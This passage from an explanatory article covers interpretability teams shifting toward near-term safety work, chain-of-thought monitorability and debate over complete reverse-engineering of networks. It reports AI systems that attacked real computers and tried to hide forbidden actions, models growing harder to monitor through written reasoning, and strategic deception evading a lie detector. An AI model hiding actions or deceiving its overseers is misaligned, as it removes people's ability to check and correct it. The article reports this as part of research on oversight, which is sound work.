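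They also list obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. Features overlap and spread across layers, autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret. Models now also act through long chains of sampled text and tool calls, which most existing techniques handle badly. They still call the ambitious programme one bet among several, and want to judge it by the tasks it helps with.

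Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes how models think at other levels of detail.

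One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, although its two measures are imperfect proxies. The other main reason is demand for investigations. After AI systems attacked real computers and tried to hide forbidden actions, Anthropic's team worked hard to find out what the models were "thinking" and which circumstances drove their decisions.

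Some researchers object to the change. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises how the field would select its methods. It argues that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and that if it has to beat less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals, the projects that continue will be those that improved a score, whether or not they improved anyone's understanding.

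The case for continuing to seek a complete account of a network seems strongest where no suitable task exists. Researchers can use a task to measure progress on a problem they already know about, but not on finding a mechanism nobody suspects. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. A complete account could in principle rule out hidden mechanisms, which neither a probe nor a finite set of interventions can do.

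It is disputed whether such an account is within reach. Henry cites a recent essay in which Goodfire claims that most neurons can now be understood, in models with up to trillions of parameters. But Goodfire says that its numbers come from preliminary audits and that its one graph of a trillion-parameter model is a hand-picked slice. It has not yet begun full audits at that scale.
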